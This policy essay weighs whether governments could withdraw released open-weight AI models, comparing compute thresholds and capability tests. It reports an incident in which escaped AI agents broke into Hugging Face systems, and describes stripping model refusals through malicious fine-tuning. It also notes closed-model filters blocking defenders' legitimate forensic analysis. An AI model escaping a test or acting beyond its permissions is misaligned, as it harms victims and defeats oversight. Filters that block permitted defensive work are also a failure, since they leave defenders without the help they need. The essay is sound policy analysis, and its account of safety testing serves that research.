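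When a single copy of a model is enough to be dangerous, removing most copies can still lower the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that each of the 1,000 people independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 50 people left, it is about 5%. The dilemma is therefore slightly overstated, since a purge could prevent many catastrophes. But a risk of 5% a year adds up to about 39% over a decade, which no government should accept. Assuming equal chances also makes the purge look more effective than it would be, because the people most willing to work at causing a catastrophe are the most likely to keep their copies.

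A line for withdrawing models therefore matters mainly for the middle band, the models that become dangerous through wide use. It should sit at the bottom of that band, because withdrawing the harmless models below it would take useful tools away from people and add almost no safety. Models that are dangerous from a single copy would also be above the line, but governments could not rely on withdrawal to control them and would need the prevention and monitoring that Barnett describes.

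Even in the middle band, reducing harm is not enough to justify a purge, because lawful users bear a large part of the burden. JP Schnapper-Casteras notes in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that nearly half the founders in a survey cited by the startup investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. He argues that governments should punish harmful conduct and leave the models alone. That policy is sensible where the police can find the people responsible and the victims can recover, but it is less convincing for harms that thousands of anonymous people cause in small amounts.

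### Would defenders lose more than attackers?

Security teams obey the law, so a purge would take the model from nearly all defenders but leave it with the many attackers who ignore the law. The open letter published by Microsoft asks for the opposite, that defenders have models comparable to the attackers'.

For example, in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. The company's engineers first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The engineers then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*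 (2026). The analysis sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

The case supports the defenders' argument only in part. Uren recounts that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in which the company had switched off their safeguards. Removing open-weight models would not have prevented the attack, and it would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate. But Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it reported the problem to the providers. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure. Lawmakers could allow this by licensing security teams to keep copies in secure custody, without letting everyone else keep them.

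Defenders can also use better models than the ones a removal order would take away. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and it believes this gap gives defenders with access to closed models time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms access to advanced models for finding flaws in important open-source software, but these programmes favour large, well-known organisations. If open models were removed without wider access to hosted ones, a hospital or small company could lose its best tool while attackers kept their copies.

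The case for leaving models with everyone is weaker still in biology, where giving defenders and attackers the same model would not give them the same chance of success. Dario Amodei's point that an attack might take much less time than a defence has some support in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A software company can often send out a repair within days, but a biological defence takes longer even when things go well. Anthropic's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

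## Would a limit on training compute sort models correctly?

A government that wants to withdraw only dangerous models needs a way to rank models by capability. Training compute is an obvious candidate, since the European Union, California and MIRI's draft agreement already use it for related purposes. But it ranks models fairly well only when they are of the same age. The models already released span several years, so a single compute limit would withdraw some weak old models and keep much stronger new ones.

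### Estimating a model's compute

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate, six times active parameters times tokens, comes to:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

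6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same totals in its database and rates both entries "confident".

The estimate is accurate only if the counts of active parameters and training tokens are right. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and an official who used that number would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly place the model above Llama 3.1 405B. Officials also can't reliably guess the number of tokens from a model's size, because the ratio varies widely. Meta used about 39 tokens per active parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, while Moonshot used about 480 for Kimi K2. Epoch AI found that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022.

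Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but the files do not record how many training tokens the developer used. A regulator has to rely on the developer for that number.

### What three lines would do

The table below compares open-weight models with thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 (the EU's) and 10^26 FLOP (California's). The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models released years apart. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The compute figures are also Epoch's, except the one for Falcon 180B, an early model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. That figure comes from applying the formula to 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens.

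| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Lines that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115 | 10^24 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131 | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | 10^24 |
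| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 112 | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149 | 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 2 | November 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 129 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Unknown | 152 | Unknown |
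| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unknown | 157 | 10^24, perhaps 10^25 |

A limit of 10^24 would withdraw every model in the table whose training compute is known, except Phi-4. That includes Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a laptop, even though it scores 16 points lower than Phi-4.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP would withdraw Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 but keep DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 20 points higher than either on the index. The two withdrawn models are about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index's lower anchor, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to GPT-5, the upper anchor.

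A limit of 10^26 FLOP would probably not require any existing open-weight models to be withdrawn. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have needed to train it on 160 trillion tokens to reach that limit, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

Some of the newest models would fall below a 10^25 FLOP limit almost regardless of how much data they were trained on. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model released in November with 23 billion active parameters. In its developers' comparison, the model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of using software tools. By the formula, it would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on 72 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen3.

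### Old and weak against new and strong

Falcon 180B took slightly more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3 but scores much lower on Epoch AI's capabilities index: 112 (90% uncertainty range 104 to 119), compared with 133 (129 to 136). A limit of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would withdraw Falcon, a 2023 model that few people would miss, and keep DeepSeek-V3.

Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-120B are a more important pair because an existing legal limit on compute falls between them. Llama took nearly eight times as much compute but scores 12 points lower, again with no overlap between the ranges. A limit between 4.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 would withdraw Llama and keep gpt-oss-120B. Any other limit would treat the two alike, so no compute limit could withdraw the stronger model and keep the weaker one.

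The same thing happens at the highest levels of training compute. Grok 3, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first that Epoch AI estimates took over 10^26 FLOP to train. It used about 70 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120B but scores two points lower, at 139. If xAI published the weights, Grok 3 would have to be withdrawn under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, while Kimi K3, which scores 157, could almost certainly stay available.

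Compute sorts models more accurately when one developer made them at the same time by the same methods. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on one day, and their scores rise with compute, from 115 for the 8B model to 125 for the 70B and 129 for the 405B. A law that covered only models from a single year would therefore misclassify fewer of them, though developers also differ in how well they use their chips. Epoch AI says that companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu are short of compute and therefore under pressure to use it more efficiently. Chinese companies like these make most of the strongest open-weight models, so a compute limit would tend to be most lenient towards the models that a regulator has most reason to examine.

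A single compute limit for all models would also miss small specialist ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that broadly favours such limits, gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. Researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

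### How fast the compute requirement falls

Newer models need less compute to reach a given level of capability because developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed falls in a year. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60.

The estimates differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who tracked how much compute language models needed to reach a given error when predicting standard passages of text. The higher one comes from a 2025 analysis by Scher, who tracked how much compute released models needed to reach a given score on benchmark indexes. Scher's measure is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it also includes gains that latecomers get by learning from earlier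 models' outputs. The law journal article cites research on image classifiers and language models which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

A rough calculation from Epoch's figures gives a rate between these extremes. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126. Phi-4 scored higher 21 months later with about one twenty-third of the compute, a sixfold reduction per year. However, Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on text written by other models, so some of the reduction depended on compute that others had already used. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives a lower figure from Moonshot, which puts Kimi K3's training at roughly 2.5 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

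These rates show how unfair a single line is to older models. If progress runs at a factor of *r* a year, a model released *t* years after another with the same compute is as capable as if its developer had used the older methods and spent this many times more:

*r*^*t*

DeepSeek-V3 came out 1.3 years after Falcon. The formula gives it an advantage worth about 4 times more compute at the slowest rate, and about 210 times more at the fastest.

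A regulator could try to correct for this by adjusting the limit for each model's release date. The law journal article discusses this idea under the name "effective compute" and notes that there is no agreed way to calculate it. The result would also depend heavily on which estimate the regulator used. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP for models released in 2024, the equivalent for models released two years later would be 1.1 × 10^24 at the slowest estimated rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the fastest. Nearly every useful language model took more compute than the lower limit, including Microsoft's tiny Phi-3-mini, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

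### When nobody knows the number

Several of the strongest open-weight models have no reliable figure for training compute. Epoch AI, for example, leaves the compute entry blank for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K3's training compute could be above or below the EU's line, because Moonshot does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it used. Moonshot has disclosed that 104.2 billion parameters are active on each token, and Applied Compute, a company that has trained the model further, also gives 104 billion. Before that disclosure, one outside estimate was about 50 billion, which would have halved any estimate of training compute. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the line. If it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it.

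Even a published estimate can be too rough to decide a case. Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also 9.7 × 10^24, and it rates that entry only "likely". A 4% error would put the model on the other side of the limit.

A law could presume that any model with undisclosed compute is over the limit until the developer proves otherwise. That works for a company seeking permission to sell a new product, but less well for released models, because it is the users who would lose the model, and the developer may be abroad, out of business or uninterested. A developer that wanted to keep its model legal would have an incentive to report a low number, and the regulator could often check only half of the calculation.

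### Which operations count

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, abandoned runs, generating artificial training data and training the "teacher" models that distillation requires. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If a regulator counted all of this compute toward these developers' finished models, the models' totals would more than double on average.

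There is no agreed standard for which compute to count. The EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would count only the training run from start to finish, leaving out discarded branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this would let companies move much of their work into exempt categories. They would count everything the developer spends on the project, including teacher models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of its teacher model, R1.

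Casper and colleagues would allow two main exemptions. Developers would not have to count compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images out of the data, or the compute behind open models and datasets published by others, because nobody can reliably trace the latter and everyone has access to the results. Regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, to prevent a company from publishing a half-finished model and then excluding its compute. Developers would submit itemised reports justifying each estimate and exemption, which auditors could check.

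These rules are meant for developers who might arrange their future work to stay under a limit. Existing models have already been trained, so their developers can only manipulate what they report. A regulator deciding on a purge should therefore choose the way of counting that best predicts what a model can do. Including the teacher model's compute can make that prediction worse. According to Counterpoint Research, a technology consultancy, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to fine-tune six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. The smallest, which could fit on a phone, has 1.5 billion parameters. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the total would be only about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding R1's 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would put it over a limit of 10^24, although it is far weaker than R1.

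The same principles would also treat similar models differently. Thinking Machines, an American company, began the post-training of its model Inkling with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Because Kimi K2.5 was open and belonged to another developer, its compute would not count towards Inkling's total.

The exemption for open resources would be a serious mistake in a purge. Suppose somebody downloads Llama 3.1 405B after a government has withdrawn it, fine-tunes it for an afternoon and publishes the result as a new model. If Meta's compute did not count, the new model's total would be close to zero. A purge would need to count all of the original model's compute towards the total for any derivative. This rule would affect many models, since Hugging Face has counted over 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family alone. Casper and colleagues leave it to others to decide how to treat such models,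 but they point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a derivative unless the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The case for using compute anyway

Training compute has the advantage of being a number. Once a law defines how to count it, a company and a regulator can disagree about the inputs, but they do not have to debate what "dangerous" means. An official with the developers' technical reports could sort dozens of models by the limit in a day, without running any of them. The result also stays valid, because nothing users do later changes how much compute went into the original training.

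The law journal article gives further reasons for a compute limit, but several of them apply mainly to new models. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which helps a government stop a run in advance but doesn't help it decide what to do about a model from 2024. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector can check a developer's claims against the invoices, though probably not for an old run in another country. High compute also indicates that a developer can afford to comply with regulation, but in a purge the burden falls on anyone who holds a copy, including students who may have little money.

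The article recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself". EU law works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under a similar rule for released models, officials could add DeepSeek-V4-Pro to the list by name, but they would need evidence of its capabilities, so that evidence, rather than compute, would decide the hard cases.

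A low filter could still save officials work. If they examined only models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, they could ignore many small models and would miss few strong general ones. The filter would have to be far lower than 10^25 FLOP to avoid missing strong models, since Kimi K2.5 comes close to GPT-5's score with 5.8 × 10^24.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars. In a post explaining the choice, MIRI says it aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and that nobody knows how much compute would be too much.

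Researchers can't calculate the answer from scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to a model's error in predicting text. A given error does not translate directly into an ability such as doing AI research, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore argues for caution and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also thinks current frontier models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. And it expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time developers would be able to do more with 10^24 FLOP than they can now. MIRI describes its 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble that this much compute will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

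A higher limit would have been easier to enforce, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave ease of enforcement less weight than safety.

One reader of the post objected that the limit is "way lower" than anything current regulations treat as frontier AI, so policymakers might dismiss it as politically impossible. The reader also suspected that the EU and California had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed in its reply that the post's contribution was to concentrate on the safety analysis. The comparison also carries less weight because the existing laws have a different purpose. Developers who cross the EU or California threshold take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, which a regulator can practically impose only on the largest developers.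 MIRI is trying to set a level below which nobody can build a superintelligence.

Another reader argued that if a superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP to train, about 27 hours on a single H100 chip, no government could enforce a limit low enough to prevent it.

MIRI's reasons for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP concern models that nobody has trained yet, so they do not justify using it to decide which existing models to delete. A government that used it that way would withdraw DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B and even Llama 3.1 8B, all of which MIRI's agreement would let people keep running.

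## Would capability tests sort models better?

Capability tests would sort released models better than training compute does, because they measure what a regulator cares about. MIRI chose compute because nobody knows what a new model can do until training ends, but that reason doesn't apply to a released model, which anyone with enough hardware can test. The tests still misclassify some models, most likely those closest to the threshold.

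A government could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones suited to someone with ten years in cybersecurity. CAISI ran its own tests and also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and level with GPT-5.2 overall. A compute limit could not classify GLM-5.2, because nobody outside its developer has a reliable figure for the model's training compute.

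### Where the line could go

One option is to withdraw models that score too high on tests of dangerous abilities, usually in biology, hacking and AI research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main methods: automated tests, experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Companies already use thresholds of this kind. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The threshold doesn't specify a test score, so somebody has to decide which scores amount to meaningful help.

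Supporters of an AI ban would care most about a model's ability to do AI research, because a model that is good at it could help build a dangerous successor. MIRI adds that if many people had such a model, inspectors would find it harder to verify limits on AI research. A regulator designing a test for this ability would have little existing work to draw on because, as Barnett concedes, nobody knows how to measure the danger.

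A score on a general index would be simpler. A law could withdraw every model that scores above 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the level of GPT-5. This would avoid the worst mistakes of a compute limit, because it would allow Llama 3.1 405B (129) and withdraw Kimi K3 (157). But a general index averages many abilities, and open models are not equally good at all of them. They lag by four months on the general index, but by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, and by about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. A regulator who relied on the general index would therefore somewhat overestimate the hacking ability of open models.

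The cybersecurity estimate has a bias too. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. An attacker also has to find those flaws, and the index covers this skill much less well.

The remaining option is a relative rule, which admits any model no stronger than a named reference model. Such a rule needs evidence like CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. Lawmakers would only have to choose a reference model whose risks they accept, rather than define "dangerous" in the abstract. If they choose a closed model, open ones will probably catch up while the bill is going through. Epoch AI estimates that an open model would match the hacking abilities of this spring's best closed model by the autumn. However, AISI warns that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps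 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The result of a relative capability test depends heavily on what a model is compared with. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assessed before release whether gpt-oss-120B would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that on most evaluations another open model already scored at or near its level. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it would fail if a government wanted to withdraw many models at once. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, could each stay because the other is about as capable. The government should instead compare each model with what people would still have after the withdrawal.

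The reference should also stay fixed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. An open-weight reference would be the most practical, since the regulator could keep a copy and run new tests on it years later, whereas a company can alter or retire a closed model at any time.

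### Why the published version is the wrong one to test

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A regulator who tested only the published version might record a refusal as a lack of ability. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that researchers working with the AI security group FAR.AI had defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

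Removing safeguards is also cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers can undo even the best tamper-resistant training with several hundred steps of further training. It adds that a model able to withstand thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

A regulator can test the version of an open model that criminals would use by removing the refusals, training the model further in the dangerous subject, giving it suitable tools and recording the best result. The regulator should make only modifications that a real attacker could afford, or every model would fail. Some people think there is no point in testing open models, because criminals will use a different version from the one that passed. Testing the modified version addresses this objection more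 directly than MacCarthy's reply, which is that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out in the first place.

Testing the worst plausible version also reduces the number of models to test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved problem. If testers have made the original model as capable as an attacker could, the result should cover most of its derivatives until someone finds better ways to improve old models.

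### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They called the method malicious fine-tuning and used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful answers.

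The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to search the web while answering specialist biology questions, including some that required finding errors planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

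Fine-tuning produced large gains in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3 scored higher on every internal biology test but one, where the fine-tuned model led by one point. In outside tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

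The extra training barely improved hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which require many linked steps, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The published gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network could not.

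OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either subject, and OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model might add slightly to what open models can do in biology.

Testing the published gpt-oss would have badly understated its abilities in biology but been roughly right about hacking. This contrast is useful to a regulator with a limited budget, but it may not hold for other models, since better tools could fix some of the hacking failures.

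The study warrants caution, partly because OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. The researchers also had little specialist training data, used simple scaffolding and relied mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably understated what those models could do. A regulator would have to treat every model alike, and at $1 million of computing each, testing fifty models would cost $50 million.

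No developer appears to have published an equivalent study of a stronger open model. In March 2026 Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The Waterloo tests came later and covered more models, but they measured whether safeguards would hold rather than the most each model could do. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' full ability (known as elicitation) and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

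### What a good result cannot rule out

A model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still be able to do it. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

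The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the tests. A law that keeps every model not shown to be dangerous will keep some dangerous ones, while a law that withdraws every model not shown to be safe may withdraw all the strong ones, including many harmless ones. The first rule suits models that are dangerous only when widely used, because the regulator can correct a mistake before too much damage is done. The second makes more sense for a model that might cause a catastrophe from a single copy, although withdrawal would be a weak remedy.

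Test conditions can also make a model look more or less capable than it is. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model may do better there than in a real attack. When GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through the simulated attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or just the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, someone might fix it with better software, so the result may understate what the model could do.

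Results also depend on who the tester assumes is using the model. Zhang complains that developers often leave this vague and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. OpenAI's million-dollar attacker has far more resources than a student with a laptop. A law that sets a capability threshold without specifying the attacker would, in effect, let testers decide which models stay legal.

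### A trial with 153 novices

High scores may also fail to translate into harm. The best evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

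The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

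This is a serious problem for a threshold based on written biology tests. The models in the trial included o3, which beat fine-tuned gpt-oss on nearly all of OpenAI's biology tests, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish than those who didn't. A regulator who withdrew models for scoring well on such tests might remove some that give novices little practical help.

But the trial does not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst case, because the participants were novices with only four hours of AI training, and skilled users with better tools might gain more. The strongest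 open models have since overtaken the ones in the trial. GPT-5, which participants received partway through, scores seven points below Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index.

A regulator could reasonably use written tests to choose models for closer study, then run human trials on the few that matter most. Eight weeks of laboratory work for 153 people is a lot to organise for every model near the threshold.

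### Mistakes near the line

Even a test of the right ability gives slightly different results each time, which matters most for models near the threshold. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepSeek-V3 on its general index is 129 to 136, which implies a standard error of about two points. Suppose every model's score has a normally distributed error of that size, and a law withdraws models with a true ability above 150. The table shows the chance that a new test would put each of three models on the wrong side of 150, assuming their published scores are their true abilities.

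| Model | True score (assumed) | Right decision | Chance of a mistake with a pass mark of 150 | Chance of a mistake with a pass mark of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 148 | Keep | 16% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149 | Keep | 31% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 152 | Withdraw | 16% | 2% |

With a pass mark of 150, the chance of misclassifying at least one of the three is about 51%. Models far from that mark are much less likely to be misclassified. Kimi K3, which scores 157, would wrongly pass about once in 4,000 tests.

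A cautious regulator might lower the pass mark to 148. This would cut the chance of wrongly keeping GLM-5.2 from 16% to 2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would probably be withdrawn by mistake. No pass mark avoids both kinds of error, so lawmakers have to decide which error they consider worse.

Repeating the tests reduces random error. Four independent rounds would halve the standard error to one point, and the chance of at least one mistake at a pass mark of 150 would fall to about 20%. The regulator could save money by repeating the tests only for models within about four points of the pass mark.

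Repeating a test doesn't correct a method that consistently misses part of a model's ability. If the testers' methods underrated every model by two points, GLM-5.2 would score 150 on average and have an even chance of wrongly staying legal, however many times they ran the test. Drawing out a model's full ability therefore matters more than asking a large number of questions.

If a law withdrew any model that failed any of several dangerous-capability tests, each added test would also raise the chance of withdrawing a harmless model. For example, if a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of three independent tests, in biology, hacking and AI research, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

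### The classified American tests

The United States already has an official capability threshold, though it applies only to hacking and the government keeps it secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

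Developers take part voluntarily and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to require a licence for developing or publishing models, so a purge would need separate legal authority.

Little else is public. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that followed in August covers a closed model only if it has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk, but does not clearly define either. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models they covered. Later in August, a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Federal agencies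 sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by early September.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering including open-weight models. Testing these models would be easy enough because anyone, including the NSA, can download the weights.

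There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers can tune their models to public ones. But a purge could not work if the list of banned models were secret, because people cannot delete a model unless they know it is banned. Anyone who wanted to challenge a decision would also need the model's score, the pass mark and the margin of error.

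## How much more capable can a model become after release?

A capability test measures what a model can do with the methods its testers know, and people keep finding better methods. In early 2025 researchers doubled an open-weight model's score on a competition maths test with 26 minutes of further training. Such gains tend to be largest in subjects where a program can check the answers, and in models with abilities that nobody had yet drawn out. An AI ban would probably slow these gains, especially for the strongest open models, but it would not stop them.

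### Four routes to a stronger model

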